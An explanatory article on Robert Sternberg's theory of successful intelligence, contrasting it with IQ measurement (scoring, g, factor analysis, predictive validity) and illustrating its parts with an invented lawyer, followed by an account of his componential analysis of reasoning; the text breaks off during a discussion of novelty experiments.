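# Sternberg's Theory of Successful Intelligence

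## What does it mean to define intelligence by IQ?

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg published the first parts of his theory of successful intelligence in the 1980s and gave it its present name in the 1990s. He defines intelligence as the integrated use of abilities to succeed in life, as the individual defines success, within a sociocultural context. Most psychologists who measure intelligence instead give people a series of short problems, compare each person's score with the scores of others of the same age, and report the result as an IQ. Sternberg developed his theory largely as an objection to this practice.

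### How a score is made

Today's IQ tests descend from one that appeared in Paris in 1905. Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon wanted to identify schoolchildren who needed special classes, and they did not trust parents to report a child's difficulties honestly. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), Binet described a series of increasingly difficult tasks, starting with following a lighted match with the eyes. The examination took at most twenty minutes and required no reading or writing.

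Test makers still choose their questions in much the same way, which Anderson describes in *Binet's Error* (2017). They record what share of people get each question right, and they keep the questions that people are more likely to get right if they do well on the others. Older children answer more questions correctly, so Binet converted the number of correct answers into a "mental age", the age at which the average child gets that many right. The German psychologist William Stern then divided mental age by actual age. The original intelligence quotient is that ratio multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old has an IQ of 120.

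The ratio breaks down for adults, because mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18. A perfectly average forty-year-old would come out with an IQ of about 40. The American psychologist David Wechsler therefore compared each person with the average for their own age group, and modern tests do the same:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score for that age) ÷ (standard deviation for that age)

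The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose thirty-year-olds solve 50 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A thirty-year-old who solves 60 has an IQ of 115, higher than about 84 percent of people that age. Only two or three people in a hundred score above 130.

An IQ is a position in a group and has no unit of its own. Someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70, and if everybody improved equally, the publisher would reset the average to 100 the next time it tested a new sample. Binet wrote that the scale ranked people but did not, strictly speaking, measure them. The journalist Walter Lippmann warned American readers in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people mistake the test for something like a ruler because its results are numbers.

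### Correlation and g

Most arguments about intelligence rest on correlations. Take a group of people who have sat two tests, and let x be each person's distance above or below the average on one test and y the same person's distance on the other. The correlation is

r = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

where Σ means the sum over everybody in the group. When the same people tend to land above average on both tests, the products xy are mostly positive and r approaches 1. When there is no such tendency, the products cancel and r is near 0. The square of r gives the share of the differences on one test that goes along with differences on the other, so a correlation of 0.50 accounts for 25 percent.

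The English psychologist Charles Spearman used correlation to study mental abilities a year before Binet's scale existed. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared boys at a preparatory school on Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two close musical tones apart. Every correlation was positive, from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between music and telling tones apart. Since no IQ test was involved, the pattern could not have come from test makers discarding questions that failed to correlate.

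The order in the table impressed Spearman more. A subject that correlated strongly with one other subject tended to correlate strongly with all of them. He reasoned that a single common function would produce this order if each activity drew on it to a different degree and also on something specific to that activity. Psychologists now call this common factor g, for general intelligence.

A small table shows how the inference works. The figures are invented, and neater than any real ones.

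| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Digit recall | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

If the four tests have only one factor in common, g, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with g. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for shape puzzles and 0.6 for digit recall reproduce all six correlations in the table. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the correlation between shape puzzles and digit recall is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The loadings can also be calculated from the correlations. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and shape puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between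 those two, gives 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, the square of vocabulary's loading. In this example, g accounts for 81 percent of the differences in vocabulary scores and 36 percent of those in digit recall.

If vocabulary and arithmetic had correlated at 0.80, one factor would leave 0.08 of that correlation unexplained, and an analyst might conclude that the two tests also share something else, perhaps schooling. Factor analysis generalizes this procedure to many tests. The analyst looks for a small number of factors whose loadings reproduce the correlations among the tests, within the error that chance would cause.

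Psychologists infer g from the observed correlations between test scores. A single cause would produce this pattern, but so would many separate mental processes if each test drew on an overlapping selection of them. McGrew, in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), therefore distinguishes "psychometric g", the calculated factor, from "theoretical g", whatever mechanism in the brain might lie behind it. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but nobody has identified such a mechanism.

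One of Spearman's measures bears directly on Sternberg's theory. Spearman asked two of the oldest children at a village school, separately, to rank their schoolmates by "sharpness and common sense out of school". After he corrected for the unreliability of such rankings, common sense correlated 0.98 with general intelligence, which would leave almost no room for a separate practical ability. But the correction is shaky with so few judges. It divides the observed correlation by a figure for how well repeated rankings agree, and in the same village data it produced one correlation slightly above 1, which is impossible. The two children's rankings may also have been influenced by how well their schoolmates did in class.

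### The hierarchy of abilities

Psychologists after Spearman found that one factor was not enough. The most widely used model today is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. At the bottom are many narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits. Above them are a few broad abilities, including fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallized ability (using acquired knowledge), memory and speed. In Carroll's version, g is at the top.

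Horn and Carroll agreed less than the joint name, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, suggests. McGrew, who worked with both men, describes it as an umbrella term that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated with them in 1999 for convenience. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction and left it out. Carroll believed g might reflect something biological but conceded it might be a mathematical artifact.

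Publishers have nevertheless built most of the major individually administered tests around the model. JoVE's *Wechsler's Contribution to Measures of Intelligence* describes the current Wechsler test for children as having 14 subtests in five groups: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. A child gets a score for each group and a full-scale IQ. The full-scale IQ estimates g but also partly reflects the specific abilities the subtests require.

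### What a score predicts

Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and a later outcome, such as grades or a supervisor's rating. Anyone who proposes a new test also has to show incremental validity, which is how much adding the test improves on predictions made from other measures alone.

A test can predict job performance fairly well on its own but add little to a prediction based on IQ. Suppose, with invented figures, that IQ correlates 0.50 with job performance and so accounts for 25 percent of the differences in performance between workers. A new test correlates 0.40 with performance. If it also correlates 0.60 with IQ, using both raises the share only to about 27 percent, because most of what the new test predicts can already be predicted from IQ. If the new test had no correlation with IQ, the share would rise to 41 percent. Even conventional tests can improve on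 predictions from general intelligence (g). Lubinski, in *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), reports that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts beyond what general intelligence provides.

A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. Graduate schools admit people partly for their intelligence, so graduate students differ less in IQ than the public does, which statisticians call range restriction. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) points out that other influences on performance then count for more. If selection halves the spread of IQ, that alone lowers a correlation of 0.50 in the whole population to about 0.28 in the selected group. A weak correlation among students at a selective university or among senior managers is therefore poor evidence that IQ matters little in general.

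### A score or a capacity

A psychologist can accept all of this and still decline to define intelligence apart from the score. Edwin Boring did so in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), where he wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." The statement is modest in context, though critics often quote it as an example of professional smugness. Boring wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence," called his definition narrow, and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed them to extend it. He also insisted that special abilities were equally important in mental life, and mentioned army surgeons who rated low on the tests but were good at their jobs.

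If the definition is more than a starting point, and intelligence simply is whatever the tests measure, then no test can leave part of it out, and Sternberg's complaint that IQ tests do so is a contradiction. Boring did not hold to the definition that strictly. By the end of the article, he describes intelligence as a "common factor" in many abilities, something like power in physics, which is a claim about what underlies the scores.

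The statement that Gottfredson drafted takes this further step openly. It appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book on intelligence and social class, and was reprinted in the journal *Intelligence* in 1997. Its 52 signatories define intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They consider it wider than book learning and include "figuring out" what to do. On this view, a test estimates a capacity that exists whether or not anyone tests it, and the estimate could be poor. The signatories hold that IQ tests estimate it well, a claim that evidence could count against.

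They also state that the tests do not measure creativity, character or personality, and are not meant to. Sternberg counts creative ability as part of intelligence, so some of the disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" should include.

The signatures are some evidence of opinion in the field, though weaker evidence than a survey would be. Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign the statement but did not let them revise it. Of the 100 who replied in time, 52 signed and 48 declined, seven of them on the grounds that the statement did not represent the mainstream. Much of the text concerns heredity and differences between racial groups, and one can accept the definition without accepting those parts.

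### What the test makers had in mind

The people who created IQ tests described intelligence in terms much closer to Sternberg's than the subtests suggest. Francis Galton had earlier tried to measure intelligence by the sharpness of people's senses. Binet replied that Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. He thought intelligence was a matter of judgment, which he also called "practical sense, initiative, the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". He distinguished judgment from memory. He and Simon were studying a girl whose memory far exceeded their own but whose judgment was so poor that they classed her as severely retarded.

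Wechsler defined intelligence more broadly still, as a person's global capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and "deal effectively with his environment", according to *David Wechsler, PhD*, a profile by Pearson, which publishes his tests. He also thought that personality contributed to intelligence. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Intelligence* notes that his definition closely resembles one that Sternberg published in 1985. Other authors' definitions are similar too. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathered some seventy definitions and found that success at some goal and adaptation to different circumstances recurred among them.

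The contrast between Sternberg and the IQ tradition is therefore partly a contrast between how intelligence is defined and what a test can measure. Binet wanted to examine judgment, but he had only twenty minutes in a quiet room and had to drop even a five-minute memorizing exercise as too long. He still included some memory tests, because judgment is hard to test in very small children. Where possible, he designed them to tempt a child lacking in judgment into an absurd answer. A short examination with standard questions can sample how somebody reasons about a problem the examiner supplies, but not how they cope with a difficult employer or whether they notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

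In *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2005), Sternberg objects that conventional tests measure mainly or only memory and analytical skills, such as recalling and recognizing information, comparing, evaluating, and judging. These skills matter in school and afterwards, but people also need to come up with ideas and put them into practice. Someone with the talents to succeed may therefore be labeled "unintelligent", while someone with fewer of those talents scores high. Sternberg would keep the tests but treat the score as one indicator among many.

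This is a fair description of what the tests contain. None of the five groups of subtests in the Wechsler scale for children is designed to test how well a child invents something or handles a practical situation. Whether the omission matters depends on how strongly these abilities correlate with the ones the tests measure. If the people who have good ideas and manage their affairs well are mostly the same people who do well on vocabulary and shape puzzles, an IQ score already identifies them. Sternberg therefore has to show that they are, to a considerable extent, different people.

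## What is successful intelligence?

In his 2005 article, Sternberg gives the definition in four parts. Successful intelligence is:

1. the ability to achieve one's goals in life, within the society and culture one lives in,
2. by making the most of one's strengths and correcting or compensating for one's weaknesses,
3. so as to adapt to environments, shape them or select new ones,
4. by combining analytical, creative and practical abilities.

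The running example is Ruth, an invented 34-year-old lawyer in the litigation department of a mid-sized American firm. She can find the weak point in an opponent's brief in an afternoon, but she loses her thread in court whenever a judge interrupts.

### Achieving one's goals

Sternberg divides the first part into three. A person has to identify meaningful goals, coordinate them into a coherent story of what the person wants from life, and make substantial progress towards them.

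Ruth went into litigation because her father was a trial lawyer. When she asks herself what she would like to have done by the age of sixty, she realizes that she cares about housing law. She wants to be the person other lawyers in her state call about evictions. She also wants to become a partner in her firm, which represents landlords, and to have dinner with her children most evenings. These goals conflict, so she gives up on becoming a partner. Ten years later she has written the handbook that the state's legal aid lawyers use. Many of them still call an older colleague first, so she has not fully reached her goal, but she has moved a substantial distance toward it.

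Sternberg does not rank occupations. He mentions plumbing and athletics alongside science and politics, and he would assess a future Supreme Court judge and a future novelist by their progress on different paths. Intelligence therefore means something slightly different for each person. But in the same passage he asks whether the person has chosen a "worthwhile" set of goals, which adds a standard beyond the person's own. He also counts "dispositions" as part of intelligence, so he would include Ruth's persistence, which most psychologists who use IQ tests would classify as personality.

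The first part also conflates the ability to achieve goals with actual progress toward them. The definition begins with the ability, but Sternberg's third sub-item requires progress. Someone may be able to reach a goal and never do so because of illness, war or a bad employer. At 34, Ruth has most of the abilities she will have at 44 but has achieved almost nothing with them.

A person's society limits which goals they can pursue. For example, a lawyer cannot specialize in defending tenants where courts do not hear tenants' cases. Society also affects which behavior achieves those goals. In *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2019), Sternberg describes successfully intelligent people as working out which opportunities already exist and which they could create.

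### Strengths and weaknesses

Sternberg bases the second part on the observation that virtually nobody is good at everything or bad at everything. This is compatible with a general factor, g, although he presents it as a qualification to talk of one. If two abilities correlate at 0.50 and each is scored like an IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, nearly a third of people will still score at least 15 points higher on one than on the other. Sternberg adds the claim that noticing this unevenness in oneself, and arranging one's work around it, is part of being intelligent.

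Sternberg gives the example of lawyers. Some may never argue in a courtroom but can put together an airtight case, while others command a courtroom with less analytical power. Britain divides this work between two professions, solicitors and barristers. American lawyers have to find the right specialty themselves, and some try to build a career on a weakness by litigating when their talent lies elsewhere.

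A lawyer who argues poorly in court can correct the weakness or compensate for it. A year of coaching could make her passable. Or she could prepare cases for a more fluent colleague to argue, so that she no longer loses cases because of the weakness, even though she still has it. Sternberg mentions team teaching as a way for one teacher to do what another does badly. He thinks good teachers differ as much as good lawyers do, since some are best in a lecture hall and others with a single student.

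Both remedies involve a trade-off. Ruth could have spent her coaching hours getting even better at writing briefs. The definition has no rule for choosing between these uses of her time, but it includes how well she chooses as part of her intelligence.

### Adapting, shaping and selecting

Sternberg distinguishes three ways people respond to their environment. They can adapt by changing themselves to fit it, shape it to fit themselves, or select a different environment and leave. Many definitions of intelligence mention only adaptation.

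This is the oldest of the four parts. It already appears in *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984), where Sternberg put the three responses in a typical order. People normally adapt first. If the environment does not suit their values, aptitudes or interests, they may try to shape it, and if that fails they may look for a new one. In his book *Beyond IQ* (1985), the order can reverse, so someone who cannot find a better environment may try again to reshape the old one.

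Ruth first adapts by rehearsing answers to likely interruptions and learning which judges want a short argument. Then she shapes her environment by persuading the head of her department to let lawyers work in pairs, one drafting and one speaking. The arrangement works well for two years, until a new head abolishes it. Finally, she moves to a legal aid organization that needs somebody to write its appeals.

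Sternberg thinks adapting matters because conditions change during a lifetime. Employers and investors may value the ability to start a company one decade and care little about it the next, and some political leaders govern well until the economy changes. But he believes that people who make a mark on their field also shape their environment. He would like selection committees to look for evidence that applicants changed the activities they took part in, rather than just taking part in many. He also connects success with selecting a new environment, saying that many of the greatest people in any one field started in another. He gives no figures for this claim, and it would be hard to measure.

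Sternberg (2018) points out in *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* that people also differ in how they balance the three responses and in how competently they do so. Successful intelligence has to be judged mostly by this balance, because a single act seldom shows whether a person chose well. Ruth's resignation could reflect good judgment about where she belongs, or she could have given up a year too early.

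Nearly everything people do at work involves changing themselves, changing their surroundings or leaving, so a list of these three responses does little to separate intelligent behavior from any other kind. Sternberg conceded in *Beyond IQ* that an account of intelligence in terms of context does not constrain behavior enough to define it, and could only be one part of a full theory. The psychologist Jonathan Baron was not satisfied with the other parts either. Reviewing Sternberg's later book *The Triarchic Mind* in *Books in Review*, Baron (1988) called the research well conducted but the framework "all-encompassing only because it is loose".

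### Three kinds of ability

The fourth part is the set of abilities a person uses to do all this. People need creative ability to come up with ideas, analytical ability to decide whether the ideas are good, and practical ability to carry them out and convince others of their worth. Sternberg holds that the same mental processes underlie all three abilities and that each requires memory.

At a legal aid organization, Ruth notices that a consumer protection law might apply to the late fees landlords charge, an argument nobody in her state has made. She works out three versions of the argument, checks them against earlier rulings, and discards two. She then looks for a client whose papers are in order and persuades a doubtful director to pay for the case. Seeing that the law might apply took creative ability, discarding two versions took analytical ability, and getting the case to court took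 practical ability. With analytical ability alone, she could have kept criticizing other people's arguments without contributing one of her own.

Sternberg means "combining" literally. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence as a Basis for Gifted Education* (2002), written with his longtime collaborator Elena Grigorenko, argues that a person who isn't outstanding in any of the three abilities can still be gifted through balance, by knowing more precisely than most people when and how to use each. Three separate test scores would probably miss this gift, because it involves switching between abilities at the right moment.

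The best balance may also depend on the job. In *The Ecological Transformation of Successful Intelligence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare university study with work on the bridge of a merchant ship, where officers have little time, cannot undo a mistake, and often come from several countries. They propose that analytical ability dominates at university, while on the bridge practical ability becomes central and creative ability gains importance when standard procedures fail. They based this hypothesis on other researchers' studies and collected no new data. They say the idea that the three abilities relate differently in different settings is largely untested, because nearly all research on the theory has taken place in schools and universities.

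### From the triarchic theory to successful intelligence

The theory is often called the triarchic theory of intelligence. Sternberg began in 1980 with a theory of the mental processes, or components, that people use to solve problems. By 1984 he thought this was incomplete and made it one of three subtheories, which is why the theory is called "triarchic". As he explains in *Beyond IQ*, the contextual subtheory deals with which behavior is intelligent, for whom and where. The experiential subtheory deals with when behavior shows intelligence most clearly, which is when a task is fairly new to the person or just becoming automatic. The componential subtheory deals with how the mind produces the behavior.

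In Sternberg and Grigorenko's account of successful intelligence, people apply mental processes, called components, to their experience in order to adapt to, shape and select their environments. The theory defines three abilities by how people use these components. Analytical ability means applying them to fairly familiar, abstract problems, creative ability means applying them to relatively new problems, and practical ability means using them to deal with one's environment.

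Analytical, creative and practical thinking all use the components, so treating the subtheories as early names for the abilities is misleading, though it makes them easier to remember. Popular summaries tend to do this. For example, The Second Principle's *Sternberg's Views on Intelligence* gives "componential intelligence" as the old term for analytical intelligence.

The larger change was in the standard Sternberg used to judge behavior. The 1984 article defines intelligent behavior as "purposive adaptation to, shaping of, and selection of real-world environments" that are relevant to one's life. This definition concerns the fit between a person and an environment and does not include success. By 1988, in the wording Baron quotes, the environments had to be relevant to one's "life and abilities", which is a little closer to the later clause about strengths.

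Sternberg added success to his account of intelligence in the book *Successful Intelligence*. In a passage from the 1997 edition, reproduced by The Second Principle, he describes successful intelligence as the kind people use "to achieve important goals". He contrasts it with "inert intelligence", which Publishers Weekly's review of the book explains as academic knowledge that does not necessarily lead to action. By this definition, fitting into one's environment is not enough, since Ruth could have settled comfortably into her old firm without reaching any of her goals.

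The same passage describes people who succeed "by their own standards or by other people's", and the two can conflict. Ruth's father might well think that a daughter who earns a third of a partner's income has failed. In their 2002 article, Sternberg and Grigorenko mention only the individual's own definition of success, and they attribute this version to Sternberg's publications of 1997 and 1999. Under this version, psychologists should not rank lives by income or title. In 1988, Baron had similarly urged theorists to start from the thinking that helps people reach their own goals instead of from outward success. But leaving the definition of success to the individual is hard to reconcile with the 2005 article's requirement that goals be "worthwhile".

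Later versions of the definition include revising one's plans. In 2018, Sternberg defined successful intelligence as the ability to make plans for one's life, carry them out, evaluate them and, "as needed, reformulate" them. Under this definition, giving up the partnership can count in Ruth's favor, whereas under the earlier wording it might look like a failure to reach her goal.

Sternberg concedes the most in the augmented theory, which appeared online in December 2019 and in a handbook in 2020. He defines successful intelligence there as the ability to "formulate, strive for, and, to the extent possible, achieve" one's goals. Choosing goals, which was part of his commentary in 2005, is now part of the definition. The definition also includes striving and allows for limits on what a person can achieve. If the state cuts its legal aid budget and Ruth's organization closes, she does not become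 less intelligent. The qualification seems fair, but it makes the definition harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how much was possible for Ruth, and a person who has achieved little can always claim that little was possible.

Sternberg's website gives a shorter definition, the ability to "set and accomplish personally meaningful goals", without the qualification. It also lists wisdom as a fourth kind of skill, which people need to ensure that their ideas serve a common good. The 2018 article also includes wisdom, though the summary of the augmented theory names only the original three abilities. With wisdom included, successful intelligence requires more than reaching one's own goals. In his later concept of adaptive intelligence, Sternberg went further and judged intelligence by its contribution to the survival and welfare of humans and other species. In *Adaptive Intelligence*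 (2021), he also describes intelligence as an interaction between a person, a task and a situation instead of a personal trait.

### How an IQ test would judge the same lawyer

Suppose that Ruth takes an IQ test at 34 and scores 130, higher than about 98 percent of people her age. The examiner does not need to know what she does for a living. If she scores 130 again at 44, then by this measure her intelligence has not changed.

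By Sternberg's definition, however, she has become much more successfully intelligent since she was 34. She had strong analytical ability then, but she had taken over her goals from her father, and her job depended on what she did worst. Now, at 44, she has her own goals, is well on the way to achieving them, and has work that suits her.

One of Ruth's former colleagues also has an IQ of 130 but is still in litigation, dislikes it, and has not thought about what else to do. IQ alone does not distinguish the two. Another former colleague has an IQ of 108, higher than about 70 percent of people her age, and runs a small practice in the town where she grew up, which is what she always wanted. Sternberg could reasonably rate her as more successfully intelligent than the litigator.

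A defender of IQ would say that Ruth and the litigator are equally intelligent and that Ruth has used her intelligence better, thanks to self-knowledge, persistence and some luck. These factors already have names, and calling them intelligence makes it harder to study how each contributes. This is a good argument for measuring them separately, but it does not settle whether a person who reasons brilliantly about contracts and never about her own life is as intelligent as one who does both. The ordinary meaning of "intelligent" probably allows either answer.

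Sternberg and the defenders of IQ also disagree about what the score of 130 measures. On the usual view, it estimates a capacity that helps explain why Ruth writes good briefs. Sternberg and Grigorenko regard all abilities as "developing expertise", which people build through an interaction of genes and environment. Vocabulary and reading questions, they argue, test what people should have learned several years earlier. In their view, the score correlates with success in school or at work because both draw on some of the same expertise, and one could just as well use grades to predict test scores. They are right that the correlation does not show that the score causes later success. But a common capacity could also produce the correlation, so their own explanation needs further evidence too.

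The IQ test has a large practical advantage because it produces a number, and a second examiner would get nearly the same one. Under Sternberg's definition, which provides no score, two careful interviewers could disagree about whether Ruth has made substantial progress, and neither could say how her progress compares with a novelist's. A law school could hardly use the definition directly to choose among 22-year-old applicants, since most of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet.

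Sternberg's own test, the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT), does not close this gap. It measures analytical, creative and practical abilities separately. In some of the questions that Sternberg and Grigorenko describe, students plan a route through an amusement park or solve analogies on the assumption that money falls off trees. These questions sample the abilities in the fourth part of the definition, but not what the students want from life, whether they know their own weaknesses, or whether they would recognize when to leave a job. If STAT scores predict grades, that is evidence for the three abilities, and only indirectly for the definition as a whole.

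## How are analytical, creative and practical thinking supposed to work?

Factor analysis groups tests on which the same people tend to do well, but it does not show what a person does between reading a question and answering it. Ellingsen and Engle (2019) explain in *Cognitive Approaches to Intelligence* that it describes how people differ on mental tests but cannot explain why. In the 1970s, Sternberg was among the psychologists who tried to find out by timing people as they solved test problems and dividing the time among separate mental steps. He later built his account of all three abilities on those steps.

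In Sternberg's theory, people use the same mental processes, called components, for analytical, creative and practical thinking, but apply them to different kinds of problem. Sternberg believes that people in every culture use these components. One of them is inference, which means working out how two things are related. A student who infers how two words in a test question are related is thinking analytically. If the student must first imagine that money falls off trees, the same kind of inference is part of creative thinking. When the lawyer Ruth infers from a judge's expression that she should stop talking, she is using inference for practical thinking.

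### Three kinds of component

Sternberg sorts the components by function. Metacomponents are the processes people use to plan their thinking, monitor it and evaluate the result. They include noticing that a problem exists, defining it and choosing a strategy. Ruth had to notice that she was losing cases for a reason, decide whether the trouble was her knowledge of the law or her nerves, and choose between coaching and a partner who could speak for her. She then had to monitor whether her choice was working.

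Performance components carry out the plan. They include inferring a relation, applying it to something new, comparing possible answers, and accepting an answer that is adequate but not ideal.

Knowledge-acquisition components are the processes people use to learn. Selective encoding is picking out the relevant information, selective combination is putting the pieces together, and selective comparison is relating them to something already known. Sternberg illustrates this with an invented word in the sentence "The blen rises in the east and sets in the west." To work out that "blen" means the sun, a reader has to pick out the rising, the setting and the two directions, combine them into the daily path of a single object, and remember that the sun follows that path.

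Sternberg and his colleagues used this approach to ask why some people know more words than others. They found that people differ in the three learning processes and in how they use clues from context. Features of the text also matter, such as whether a clue comes before or after the unknown word. Some children also hear and read far more words than others. A low vocabulary score can therefore reflect poor learning or little opportunity to learn, and an examiner cannot tell which from the score alone.

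Most real tasks draw on all three kinds of component. *Developing Successful Intelligence in Global Academia* (Yu, Xu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a student writing an essay based on several sources. The student plans the essay (metacomponents), infers each author's position (performance components) and combines ideas from different sources into a new understanding (knowledge-acquisition components).

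### Timing an analogy

Sternberg measured performance components with a method called componential analysis. The researcher proposes a series of steps, assumes that each takes a certain time, and checks whether the total matches the time people actually take.

In a figure analogy, for example, a small white square is to a large white square as a small black circle is to one of four options: a large dark gray circle, a small white circle, a small gray triangle or a large white square. Sternberg divides solving such a problem into seven components. The times below are invented.

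| Component | What the person does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Takes in the seven figures | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Inference | Sees what changed between the two squares: size | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Mapping | Relates the first square to the circle, which differs in shape and color | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Application | Enlarges the circle in the same way and expects a large black circle | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
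| Comparison | Checks the four options | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Justification | Accepts the dark gray circle as the closest, since no option is exactly right | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Preparation and response | Gets ready and presses a button | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4.0 |

In general, the response time is

T = c + n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + n₃t₃ + …

where each n is the number of times the problem requires a component, each t is how long that component takes, and c is the time for preparation and response, which is the same in every problem.

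A stopwatch measures only the total time, so the researcher has to vary the problems to find the time each step takes. Suppose the researcher shows the two squares in advance and starts the clock when the other figures appear. By then the person has already encoded two figures and made one inference. The time drops from 4.0 to 3.2 seconds, so those three steps take 0.8 seconds. In another problem, the square changes color as well as size, which requires a second inference, and showing the squares in advance saves 1.2 seconds. The extra inference accounts for the difference of 0.4 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds for each encoding. With many such problems, researchers can use a statistical procedure called regression to find the times that best fit all the results.

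The calculation assumes that people finish one step before starting the next. If they begin to compare the squares while still taking in the circle, the times calculated for each step are wrong. Several critics raised this problem, and Sternberg (1980), in *Claims, Counterclaims, and Components*, agreed that people probably do not work strictly step by step in many tasks, but defended the simple model as a first approximation. He also admitted that his initial theory of how people did a task had seldom been correct, and that he had revised it after studying where its predictions failed. Revising a model this way is reasonable as long as the new version also fits the times of a new group of people, a check he recommended.

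A component differs from a factor such as g, which factor analysis can find only if people differ. If everybody took exactly 0.4 seconds to make an inference, inference would produce no factor, but a researcher could still measure it by comparing easy and hard problems. In a 1977 book, Sternberg implied that components were more basic than factors. By 1980, he thought that arguing over which was more basic was like arguing over whether the chicken or the egg came first.

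### What the response times showed

If one set of processes serves many kinds of thinking, the same components should turn up in different tasks. Sternberg and Martin Guyote tested this with two kinds of logic problem. One kind gives the premises "all A are B" and "x is an A", and the other gives "if A is true, then B is true" and "A is true". They paired problems that should require the same steps. Sternberg reports that people solved 82 percent of one kind and 83 percent of the other, taking an average of 13.4 and 13.5 seconds, and that the answers correlated at 0.97 across the pairs. This is good evidence of shared processes, but both tasks are formal logic, so it is weaker evidence that the same processes serve practical tasks such as handling an awkward conversation with a judge.

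Sternberg also timed people on problems in which they are told, for example, that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Susan, and have to say who is tallest. He found that most people used both language and mental pictures, while some relied mainly on one or the other. The times for the verbal steps correlated with verbal ability but not with spatial ability, and the reverse was true for the spatial steps. Two people with the same score may therefore have used different abilities to get it. Similarly, a test of verbal analogies may in practice mostly measure vocabulary.

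Spending longer on a step was sometimes better. As children grew older, they at first spent less time encoding the figures in an analogy, but later spent more. Sternberg thinks the older children had realized that careful encoding would save time on later steps. On difficult reasoning problems, better reasoners spent relatively more time on overall planning at the start, while poorer reasoners spent relatively more on planning individual steps along the way.

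Sternberg explains the planning result in the same way, saying that time spent planning helps later. That is plausible, but spending a larger share of time on planning is weak evidence for it. If two people both plan for two seconds, and one finishes in eight seconds while the other takes twelve, planning takes up 25 percent of the quick person's time and 17 percent of the slow person's. The quick person's share may be larger only because they are faster at everything else.

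Sternberg compared the time each person spent on each component with their scores on conventional reasoning tests. As he expected, the times for inference, mapping, application, comparison and justification all tended to correlate with the scores. The most surprising result was that the highest correlation was usually with c, the time that stays the same in every problem. This constant was supposed to cover little more than getting ready and pressing a button.

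Sternberg concluded that c must also include something intellectually important that people do in every problem, such as deciding how to approach it. This led him to the idea of metacomponents. *The Nature of Mental Abilities* describes four levels: whole tasks, their subtasks, the components that make up the subtasks, and the metacomponents that control how the components are used.

The constant is an awkward basis for this conclusion because it contains everything that takes the same time in each problem, which could include planning but also alertness or how long somebody hesitates before answering. Speed alone is a less likely explanation, since component times tended to correlate with tests of reasoning but not with tests of perceptual speed. Hunt suggested in *Intelligence as an Information Processing Concept* that all mental processes seem to compete for a general supply of attention,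 and that some people have more of it. That would help explain why nearly all mental tests correlate, without assuming a separate set of planning processes.

### Can novel problems measure creativity?

In Sternberg's theory, creative thinking means applying the components to something relatively new. To study it, he and his colleagues used concepts that would be unfamiliar to most people. They told 80 people that some objects are green and some are blue, but others are "grue", meaning green until the year 2000 and blue afterwards, or "bleen", meaning the reverse. Both words come from a puzzle about prediction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman used in the 1950s. In another version, the planet Kyron has inhabitants called kwefs, who are born old and die old, and balts, who are born young and die old.

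The participants had to predict a later state from incomplete information about an earlier one. For example, an object that looks green in 1990 could be either green or grue, and they would have to see it after 2000 to know which. Sternberg timed the steps as he had with analogies. Switching from the ordinary ideas of green and blue to grue and bleen, and back again, was an especially useful step for measuring how well people cope with novelty.

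"Grue" is strange both because objects do not normally change color on a fixed date and because the word is unfamiliar, and somebody who struggles with it may be having trouble with either. Tetewsky and Sternberg's (1986) *Conceptual and lexical determinants of nonentrenched thinking* therefore treated the naturalness of the event and the familiarity of the name as separate variables in two experiments.

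In a later experiment with ordinary words, reported in *If dancers ate their shoes*, Sternberg and Gastel (1989) gave 60 Yale undergraduates 216 short problems each: analogies, series to complete, and groups of words to extend. Before half of the problems, the students read a statement they were to accept as true. The statement could be familiar or false, and relevant to the problem or not. For instance, students told that the hand is the organ of hearing had to complete "eye is to blinding as hand is to" with "deafening". Without the statement, the answer was "numbing".

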